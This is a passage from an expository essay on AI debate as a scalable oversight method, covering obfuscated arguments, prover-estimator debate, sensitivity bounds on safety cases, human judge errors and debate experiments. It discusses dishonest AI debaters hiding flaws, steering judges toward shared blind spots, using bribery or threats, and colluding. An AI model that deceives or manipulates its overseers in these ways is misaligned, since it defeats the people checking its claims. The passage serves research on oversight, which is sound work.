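Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Nothing in the post ruled out a judge staying safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the new protocol does not solve the examples in that post.

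She saw two possible ways around the problem. First, it may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She suspected that the honest players in her own experiments could have used independent lines of evidence more. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters *would* know which part of an argument contained a flaw, if there were one, as with the proof behind a primality test. Such a protocol could accept some honest arguments that are both large and unstable. Prover-estimator debate can't do this, because it treats Bob's doubts the same way whether or not Alice would have noticed a flaw.

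Irving agreed with her assessment and said that the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to see more experiments with human participants. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written in the post that their paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the result. It establishes that an honest opponent can discourage obfuscation without finding the flaw, which nobody had shown for recursive debate with limited debaters. But it doesn't help an honest manager or engineer whose correct argument is long and delicate.

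Pfau suggested testing how common stable arguments are with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau was not sure what would count as independent evidence for that. Claims about how a capable system would choose to pursue its goal may be similar, because they also depend on which of several workable methods is the natural one.

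### Training models with the protocol

The first attempt to train language models this way, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), had discouraging results. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and estimator both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. A much stronger model replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority verdict.

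Guan and Hou followed the leader-follower advice by updating the estimator every step and the prover every fifth step. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared gap between its probabilities and the judge's answers, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning on its payoff from the debates.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average payoff stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did little better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training steps. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50%.

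Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can find, and call it structural rather than a matter of scale. But they also list the small models and shallow debates among its likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The theorem's conditions did not hold when a subclaim had no bearing on the claim above it, because there was no valid decomposition. Guan and Hou did not build any arguments with hidden flaws, so we still don't know how trained models would handle obfuscation.

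### An unstable case for the hospital system

In both cities from the obfuscated-arguments example, Alice's case that nobody will be refused care needs all 10,000 final claims to be true. The claim about unanswered text messages is false in the first city, while every claim is true in the second. Suppose both cities set the payments for ρ = 2, which would earn an honest Alice 1/32, or about 0.031, if her argument were as stable as that setting requires.

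In the second city, Bob can do well by lying. He gives Alice's conclusion a probability of zero and the pieces she selects probabilities of 90%, 99%, 99.9% and finally 99.99%, linking his doubts so that his estimates in each round are consistent with those in the last. Alice knows that all these figures are too low, but her average reward from the comparisons between rounds is zero. When a person confirms the last claim, she receives 0.0001, about one three-hundredth of the reward she should have received for the truth.

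In the first city, an honest Bob can give the same figures. Alice doesn't know which claim is false, so her expected payoff is zero. The only difference between the cities is that, on average, one debate in 10,000 will end at the text-message claim, and Alice will lose nearly a full point.

The protocol therefore gives neither city a reason to accept Alice's answer. This protects the first city from a system that would have closed a stroke patient's record, but it also leads the second city to reject a system that would not have refused anyone. Resetting the payoffs to ρ = 10, the true value for this argument, would restore the formal guarantee in the second city, but the honest payoff would then be 1/100,000, which is too small to train on.

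Alice could try a better argument, that no patient can be refused care as long as any two of three safeguards work. The safeguards might be a telephone call to everyone who doesn't reply, a nurse's review of each closed record and a daily check by an outside inspector. With all three in place, ρ for that step is only 1.5. But "the nurse reviews each closed record" has to hold for every record on every day, so if Bob doubts it, Alice has to defend another long list of claims that must all be true.

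## Why "this goal is safe" is harder to debate than "this goal is harmful"

In the city whose hospital system was safe, Alice's case needed 10,000 claims to be true at once, so prover-estimator debate could not reward her properly. If the system had been dangerous and she had known why, she could have named one kind of patient and one decision that would harm them. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 makes it possible to quantify this difference by tying the number of debates a judge needs to how easily a few mistakes could overturn the argument.

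### Object to the argument, or sample from it

The protocol drops Bob's probability estimates and gives him a simpler job:

1. Alice answers the question, splits the claim into *q* subclaims and states whether each one is true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule, or she loses at once.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the result is above a limit ρ, set in advance, Alice loses.
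3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion. Alice then defends her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. After *d* splits, a person judges the claim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it, and Bob wins if not.

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI system that has done social science research. Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and she puts the number at 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Even if Bob hasn't read any of the papers, picking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one that doesn't support it.

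If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets him object to this argument instead of searching it. Alice can't avoid the objection by exaggerating, because if only 49 papers support the assumption and she says that all 99 do, more than half of her answers are false and Bob's chance of finding a false one rises to 51%.

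### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob's calculation uses a measure from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

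minimum of Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

With 66 of the 99 papers in favour, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of a very large number of papers are in favour, the total approaches 4, because a sixth of all the papers would have to change sides, and a sixth is a quarter of two thirds. If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

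*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) gives an equivalent definition of the same number as a packing problem. Each sensitive block gets a weight, and the goal is to make the total weight as large as possible while the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) relates this number to randomized certificate complexity, a 2008 measure of how many bits a checker who reads at random must look at on average, so the connection with spot checks is older than its use in debate.

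Once Bob has the weights, he picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Correcting all her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so her wrong answers form a sensitive block, with a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, or Bob would have objected. He therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of her wrong answers, which leaves her defending another false claim at the next level. After *d* splits, the chance that she loses is at least

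1/ρ^*d*.

### What improves, and what no protocol can improve

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, so a false answer about text messages carries the same minimum risk as any other.

Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice wins every debate against any Bob if she has an argument within the limit and can answer every subclaim in it. Bob's random choice works against any Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt to her as the follower does in a Stackelberg equilibrium. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't have to judge whether any subclaim is true. With ten subclaims, he has at most 1,023 blocks to consider.

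The limit on sensitivity remains, and Li and colleagues prove that it has to, as long as human judgement is a black box. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker who can see the whole argument, talk to Alice and ask the human-judgement oracle questions in any order. If every step in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least

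(1 − 2ε) ρ^*d*

questions. The hospital case shows why. Start with the city in which all 10,000 claims are true, and imagine 10,000 others, each with a different single claim that is false. A checker who asks 1,000 questions can't look at every claim more than a tenth of the time. There must be some city whose one false claim the checker misses at least nine times in ten, and on those occasions the city looks exactly like the safe one.

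The bound counts the questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't violate it, because Bob has already worked through all 10,000 questions even though the judge asks only one.

There are two possible ways to avoid the bound. The proof concerns one argument at a time, so a different argument for the same conclusion might be less sensitive. Human answers may also follow patterns, so that a checker can infer what people would say about one hospital from what they say about another, whereas a black box could return anything. Li and colleagues think further progress depends on relaxing the black-box assumption. The classical way to do so would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement, which they consider implausible, though they leave room for other ways. The low-degree oracles that Chen and colleagues study have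 the kind of extra structure that would help.

### One rule, two answers

Li and colleagues don't discuss stated goals. The figures for the hospital system from here on are new calculations based on their definition.

Suppose the debaters agree on a list of *q* harms the system could cause, and that its goal is harmful if at least one of them would happen. (Whether anyone can draw up a complete list is a separate problem.) If Alice says "harmful", she marks one harm as real. Her conclusion depends only on that answer, so the named harm is the only sensitive block and the sensitivity is 1. If she says "safe", she marks every harm as ruled out. A mistake about any of them would overturn her conclusion, so each harm is a sensitive block by itself and the sensitivity is *q*.

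The rule and the list are the same for both answers. The earlier table of goal claims put "harmful" in NP and "safe" in coNP, and the sensitivity measures how much harder that difference makes "safe" to debate.

Each level of splitting multiplies the work needed to catch a false answer. The table compares arguments with four levels of splitting. The last two columns give the number of debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer, and the minimum number of human answers any protocol needs to be right 95% of the time.

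| What every split looks like | ρ | ρ⁴ | Debates | Minimum for any protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all of which must hold | 10 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 9,000 |
| A vote with two thirds in favour | 4 | 256 | 766 | 231 |
| One decisive subclaim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is for a safety case that is a ten-way conjunction at all four levels, as Alice's was. If only the top level has this form and the other three are votes with two thirds in favour, the product is 10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 640. That is much better than 10,000, so it matters what supports each claim that a harm is ruled out.

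An argument's depth also matters. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. She added that stability trades off against compactness, and that an argument should be judged by how fast exploring it reveals which debater is dishonest. A short conjunction can do well by that standard. Two levels of ten-way splits give a factor of 100, less than half the factor for four levels of comfortable majorities.

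Real safety arguments tend to be conjunctions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of one about cyberattacks, with only seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. One of their two methods adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. A sensitivity of 7 magnifies doubts in the same way. For 10,000 components, the same sum would require 99.9995% confidence in each.

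### The chain of events behind a named harm

"Harmful" has a sensitivity of 1 only at the level where Alice names the harm. She still has to argue that it would happen. For the text-message flaw, she might claim:

1. The hospital system would start texting patients to ask whether they still need to be seen.
2. It would close the record of anyone who doesn't reply.
3. Some patients who don't reply will need urgent care.
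4. No member of staff would notice the closed record in time.
5. People would say that such a patient had been refused care.

The story fails if any link fails, so this step has a sensitivity of 5. If a person can judge each link directly, the sensitivity of the whole argument is 1 × 5 = 5. If each link needs its own five-link argument, the total rises to 25, and another level of five-link arguments raises it to 125.

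A second route to the same harm would make Alice's claim more likely to be true, but it would not lower the sensitivity, which is still 5. Suppose the system would also close the records of patients whose phone numbers are out of date, and this story has five links too. If the links fail independently and each has a 90% chance of holding, a single story has a 59% chance of being true and at least one of the two has an 83% chance. If Alice is lying about the harm, each story must contain at least one false link, and may contain only one. Bob then has 2 false links among 10, so his chance of picking a false one is still 1 in 5.

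A shorter route does lower the sensitivity. If one story has five links and the other has three, Bob can sample from the shorter one, and the sensitivity is 3. Redundant evidence lowers it too. If Alice has five sound pieces of evidence that a patient would come to harm, and any three would be enough, then three would have to be wrong before the conclusion fails, so the sensitivity falls to 5/3.

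A safety claim has the opposite structure. To rule out a harm, Alice only has to show that one link in the chain of events leading to it would fail, but she has to do this for every harm on the list. If the list has three harms, each with one obvious obstacle, she has to argue three points for the safety claim, compared with five for the five-link harm claim. Safety becomes the harder claim when the list is long, and it would be very long for a system that can change anything in a city's hospitals.

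None of these figures include the work of finding the harm. In that city, a convincing case for "harmful" would take little work to present, but nobody can make it because neither debater has noticed the text-message flaw.

### Making "safe" cheaper to defend

Alice could make the weaker claim that fewer than *m* of the *q* harms would occur, while still marking all *q* as ruled out. Her conclusion would then fail only if she were wrong about at least *m* of them, so the sensitivity falls from *q* to *q*/*m*. With 10,000 possible harms and *m* = 100, the sensitivity is 100. The weaker claim is reasonable if the harms are minor and similar, such as a patient waiting ten minutes longer than planned, but not if one of them is a stroke patient going untreated, because the claim could be true even if that happened.

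A margin inside each harm is easier to accept. If the hospitals need 40 nurses on a shift and have 60, Alice can be wrong about 20 of them and the shift will still be covered. The sensitivity of "enough nurses will turn up" is then 60/21, or about 2.9, compared with 40 if the hospitals had only the 40 nurses they need. Margins like this reduce the work needed at the lower levels, but they don't shorten the list.

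Redundant safeguards work in a similar way and have the same limit. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. They also review seven alignment techniques, including debate, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions that would make one technique fail would make others fail too.

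Fractional block sensitivity is a pessimistic measure because it allows errors to occur together. If any one of three safeguards would prevent a certain harm, the sensitivity of "this harm is ruled out" is 1, and the city can't lower it by adding more safeguards. Across *q* harms with separate safeguards, "safe" still has a sensitivity of *q*, since a dishonest Alice may have invented all three safeguards for one harm and told the truth about the rest. A safeguard that covers every harm would lower the sensitivity at the top level to 1, but its own support is usually another conjunction, as it was for the nurse's review of closed records.

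Alice could also make a claim about expected harm. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage. They suggest that developers may be able to support the second, weaker claim with more confidence. For the hospital system, Alice might claim that it would wrongly turn away fewer than 20 patients a year on average, and estimate the average at 5. If each of 10,000 possible faults would add at most a tenth of a patient to that average, she would have to be wrong about at least 150 of them for it to reach 20. The sensitivity is 10,000/150, or about 67.

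The calculation assumes that no single fault is very large. Suppose there are 30 further faults, such as sending every ambulance to the wrong hospital for a day, each enough to reach the limit of 20 by itself. Each is a sensitive block and adds 1 to the total, which rises to about 97. If all 10,000 faults were this serious, the total would be back at 10,000. So expected-harm claims can make debates about everyday errors practical, but they help little with a goal whose possible consequences are mostly disasters.

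### Formal proof for the parts that must all hold

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability because human judgement is imprecise. That reason doesn't apply to a mathematical subclaim that a computer can check, so Alice could give formal proofs for the long conjunctions about software and use debate only for the claims that need human judgement.

Suppose that 9,960 of the 10,000 claims concern what the scheduling software can do, and that Alice proves them all in Lean. People then have to judge the other 40 claims, plus a new claim that the formal statement means what the city thinks it means. All 41 have to hold, so the sensitivity is 41. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because nobody has to ask a person about the proved steps.

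Proofs are much better than tests at showing that something never happens. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), which uses an AI agent to design protocols that keep networked computers in agreement, notes that even extensive testing can't establish safety for every possible order of events. A proof assistant can check every execution that a formal model allows. AI systems can also write much of the proof. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), the leading language models of early 2026 were already good enough at Lean to verify non-trivial research papers.

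However, *EconCSLib* notes that a statement Lean accepts is correct only relative to its assumed premises, and the project includes an interface for people to validate the results. This limit matters for the forty-first claim. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on the formal verification of plans made by AI agents and found that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, which risks false assurance.

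This could easily happen in the city with the text-message flaw. Someone might define "refused care" as "the system marks the patient as refused". If a patient failed to answer a text message, the software would close the record without marking the patient as refused. Lean would then accept a valid proof that nobody is ever refused care, and the stroke patient would still go untreated. Dung and Mai make the general point in a footnote that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow and so allow catastrophic outcomes.

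A proof works best when the property is simple enough for people to recognise. For example, "The software cannot close a record without a nurse's signature" is a single claim about code that covers every record on every day. The debate would still have to address whether tired nurses would sign without reading.

### When neither claim can win

Suppose the limit is ρ = 5 in both cities, which is just high enough for a five-link story about a named harm. In the safe city, Alice can't win with "safe", because her ten-way conjunctions exceed the limit. She can't reliably win with "harmful" either, because no harm she names is real and Bob will eventually sample a false link. In the city with the text-message flaw, "safe" fails for the same reason. "Harmful" is the right answer there, but Alice doesn't know about the flaw, so any harm she names is a guess.

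The two cities' debates end the same way, even though their correct answers are opposite. Alice's loss shows only that she could not make a robust enough argument for her answer. Each city then has to act on a rule it chose beforehand.

Barrett and colleagues' method makes this third outcome explicit. If investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt about part of a safety case, they mark that part "unsupported", and the label passes upwards to the main claim. Whether the system can then be deployed depends on what the regulator requires. A regulator who requires a supported safety case would refuse permission, while one who requires proof of danger before stepping in would let the system run.

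Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard rejecting unstable arguments as cautious, and it does keep doubtful code out of use when a debater is defending its own software. But if Alice has to prove that a goal is *harmful*, rejecting her unstable argument favours the system. The protocol is cautious only if the burden of proof falls on the claim that the goal is safe.

Legislators face a version of this choice. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in the US Congress on advanced AI models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let the government prohibit a model's release or use only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. If nobody could establish such a threat, the release would stand. Safety advocates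 objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Forbidding the system by default in both cities would needlessly keep waits long in the safe one, while allowing it in both would eventually let it close a stroke patient's record in the other. Allowing the system at least makes it practical to investigate allegations of harm. When a person can judge each link in a five-link story, 14 debates give a 95% chance of exposing a false allegation, so the 30,000 debates needed for one full safety case would be enough to test about 2,100 named harms. But someone would still have to think of the unanswered text message before it could be tested.

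## Human judges of predicted consequences

Once somebody has thought of the unanswered text message, a debate about it can narrow to one small question, which the judge asks a person. The theorems assume that the person answers correctly. How safe this assumption is depends on the kind of question that remains.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Suppose the hospital system has submitted a plan and the software to carry it out, and the debaters are arguing over the five-link story about the closed record. Whether the software closes the record of a patient who doesn't reply is a fact that an engineer can check by running it. Whether a member of staff would notice the closed record in time is a forecast. Nobody can check it until the system has been running for a while, and by then a patient may have come to harm. Whether that patient was "refused care" is a value judgement, because two people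 can agree about everything that happened and still give different answers.

If the system has stated only a goal, there is no software to run, so "it would close the record" is also a forecast. Four of the five links are then forecasts, and the last is a value judgement. Old records may give the city evidence about one of the forecasts by showing how many patients who ignored a reminder later needed urgent care.

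The oracle model covers all three kinds of question in that its black box answers any question. But the theorems only compare the debate's verdict with the one people would have reached by answering every question in the argument themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that such analyses treat human judgements as defining what is correct. This suits value judgements, if "refused care" means whatever careful people would call refusing care. It does little harm for facts that people can look up. For forecasts, however, people can only say what they expect, and they may be wrong.

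Debate researchers say openly that their approach relies on human judgement. UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which leaves out value questions, lists "good human input" among its assumptions, meaning that human answers, including simulated ones, must reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that debates produce.

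Forecasts about a capable system's behaviour may not meet that standard. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use "fuzzy tasks" to mean tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that such tasks are common in alignment research and could lead to convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. They also doubt that existing debate protocols can handle these tasks, because the protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source of error.

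### Why the judge has to be a black box

Theorists model the human judge as a black box because people can answer questions, but nobody can write out human judgement as a formula. As a result, theorists can't use some of the best-known results in the theory of proofs.

One of them is IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. It shows that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker that doesn't trust it of any true statement in PSPACE. The 2018 debate theorem reaches the same class with two provers, so Bob might seem unnecessary.

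The proof turns logic into algebra by writing true as 1 and false as 0. Then "*x* and *y*" becomes the product *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas give the right results for zeros and ones, but they also have values at other numbers. For example, if *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, "*x* and *y*" is 15, though the proof itself uses a finite field, in which the numbers wrap around. A prover who lies about the statement has to present a false polynomial of low degree at some stage, and checking it at one random number almost certainly exposes the lie, as with the low-degree oracles that Chen and colleagues study.

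Now suppose that part of the statement is a question for a nurse, such as whether a record describes an urgent case. The record is a string of zeros and ones, but the algebraic check would also need the nurse's opinion of strings containing other numbers, such as 3, which can't be real records. Even if the nurse answered, the answers would not have to fit a low-degree polynomial. A cleverer proof can't fix this in general. If a black box that gives random answers replaces the nurse, then with probability one, PSPACE for computations that may consult the box contains problems that no single prover can prove to the checker.

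A result *relativises* if it still holds when everyone can consult the same black box. The 2018 debate theorem relativises because its proof uses only alternating moves, and at the end the judge asks the nurse about a real record. The theorem that two cooperating provers can reach NEXP does not relativise, for the same reason that IP = PSPACE does not. The result holds again if the provers compete and can cross-examine each other. To use a single prover, Chen and colleagues have to assume more about the computation or the black box.

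A theorem that holds for every black box still holds when the black box is mistaken human judgment. For example, if every nurse in the city assumes that a patient who doesn't answer a text message has recovered, a well-run debate will efficiently reach the conclusions that follow from that assumption.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

Independent mistakes are fairly easy to correct by majority vote. If each person has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the majority of a panel of 31 is right about 87% of the time. But if a widespread misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 13% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

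In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing capable AI systems, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris argues that debaters can steer arguments towards such blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, but warns that they help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and can amplify errors that jurors share. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists cruder ways to exploit a judge, including bribery and threats. A threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

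### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to tolerate some of these mistakes. He assumed that people answer at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. If *μ* is the distribution from which the questions come, the assumption is

P_{*x*∼*μ*}[people are wrong about *x*] ≤ *ε*.

Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, then chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from *μ* as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an *ε*-fraction of wrong answers. Irving was less sure what happens when their ability is limited.

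Suppose *ε* is 1% and Alice's case about the hospital system ends in 10,000 equally likely questions. Bob may overrule up to 100 answers. Overruling one is enough to defeat an argument in which every claim must hold. If only six in ten subclaims had to hold at each of the four levels, and all of them were true, he would need to overrule 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 answers. That is more than his limit, so Alice would win.

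Irving pointed out that it matters a great deal whether *μ* describes the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters bring to them. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within the small fraction people get wrong, so good judgement on everyday questions is not enough. Questions about what a very capable system would do to a city's hospitals are strange in this way.

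Counting everyday questions also gives Bob too much power. If there are a million equally common questions, Bob may overrule 1% of them, or 10,000, which is enough to include every answer in Alice's case. A commenter made a similar point with the example of a black box that reports whether computer programs stop. Bob could overrule every answer that bears on the program under debate, because those answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs.

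Bob's rule is far too large to write down, so Irving suggested storing it in a saved copy of Bob, whom he called Cliff. The judge asks Cliff whether to reject a question, resets him after each answer, and samples questions from *μ* to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

The same commenter asked how to measure *ε* when many questions have no known answer to compare with. A reply suggested giving larger teams of experts more time and using their answers as a standard. Failing that, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Larger teams might well find errors in a reading of the hospital software, but they would still be guessing whether a nurse will notice a closed record next year. UK AISI's list of open problems includes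 whether prover-estimator debate could let the estimator block questions that exploit human bias.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this. Lechner and colleagues model the learning as a game with many rounds. In each round a question arrives, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, both debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. They know only a list of possible judges, each of whom implies a different set of correct answers or accepts different arguments for them. The *debate learning dimension*, *d*, is the number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can be forced to make when they use the best fixed strategy and every verdict is right.

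If the judge gets *k* rounds wrong, then for every *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a list of judges for which any learner makes on the order of *kd* mistakes. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, whatever the list. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label after each round, and all but *k* of these labels are correct. The number of mistakes is then at most *k* plus a term on the order of √(*kL*) + *L*, where *L* measures how hard the problem is.

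The difference is large even when *d* and *L* are both only 10. If ten of 1,000 debates are wrongly judged, the ordinary learner makes about 30 mistakes, assuming the unstated constant is one. The upper bound for debate is 1,600 mistakes, which is more than the number of debates and so gives no guarantee. Real debaters might do much better, since these figures are worst cases over constructed lists of judges. But a model trained with a 99% reliable judge won't necessarily be that reliable itself.

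Setting the debaters against each other can also hinder learning. A responder that tries only to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to make an effort. In the worst case, its opponent has an unanswerable argument in every round and every strategy loses, so always conceding counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which such a responder lets a false answer stand indefinitely, and the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. If the responder instead minimises only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

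That change is not always enough. In another example, the correct answer to every question but one is "no", regardless of the judge. To defend "no" against an opponent, the proposer has to pick the one of two arguments that this judge accepts on that question, and earlier verdicts don't help predict which one that is. Opposing debaters can therefore get half the answers wrong, however long they train, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

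Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating debaters deserves more attention. Their debaters both have the goal of helping the judge reach the truth. A city still investigating one of the debaters could not assume that it has this goal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters whose rewards are not opposed may gain by working together at the expense of accuracy.

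### People who carry out a check wrongly

Zhang and colleagues model a different kind of error, in which a person knows what to check but makes a mistake while doing it. A single AI system defends a claim, and the person tests it in small steps. In their main example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists *J* requirements and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check misses it with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser executes each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the chance that a false claim passes is at most

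*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each pass multiplies a running measure of evidence by 1/*q̄*, and the organiser accepts the claim when this measure reaches 1/*δ*. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the AI system adapts its answers. But every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the system always answers adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a *cⁿ* chance of passing *n* checks.

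The same formulas apply to the hospital debates, with *δ* set at 5%. For a five-link story about a named harm, a person who executes 99% of checks correctly needs 14 passes, and a true story has at least an 87% chance of surviving them. At 95%, the person needs 15 passes and the guarantee drops to 46%. For a safety case with 10,000 claims, the person needs about 30,000 passes. Even one botched check in 10,000 lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true case to 5%. (The real chance may be higher, since a botched check can still pass by luck.)

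Rounds don't have to be independent, but *c* must hold for every check, whatever has happened before. If everybody misjudges one link every time, *c* is zero for that link and the guarantee no longer holds. Each application also needs its own value of *c*. An organiser could estimate it using old schedules with known conflicts, but nobody has a comparable set of answers for what hospital staff would notice under a system that has never run. Zhang and colleagues tried a related procedure with AI systems in both roles, so they did not measure human error either.

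### Debates about answers that experimenters can check

The first experiments with AI debaters mostly concerned facts hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Both compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people did the debating, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models could help too. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, which can be checked against the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits on tasks where judges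 could see everything.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps such judges. A stronger model wrote solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark. In the consultancy version, the model then defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

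| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

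Only the first three results are statistically significant gains. The first row has a range because the gain depended on the judge's instructions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. The two judges who gained nothing tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings and treat this explanation as a well-supported hypothesis. In a June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, they added a mathematics task and described the dividing line between the two groups as a threshold in the judge's capabilities.

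Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The theorems depend on many rounds of splitting a claim, so this experiment supports the use of a critic but doesn't test the theorems. The experiment also covered only problems where a single input can show that a program is wrong. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help with long-term planning, but they say they have not shown this.

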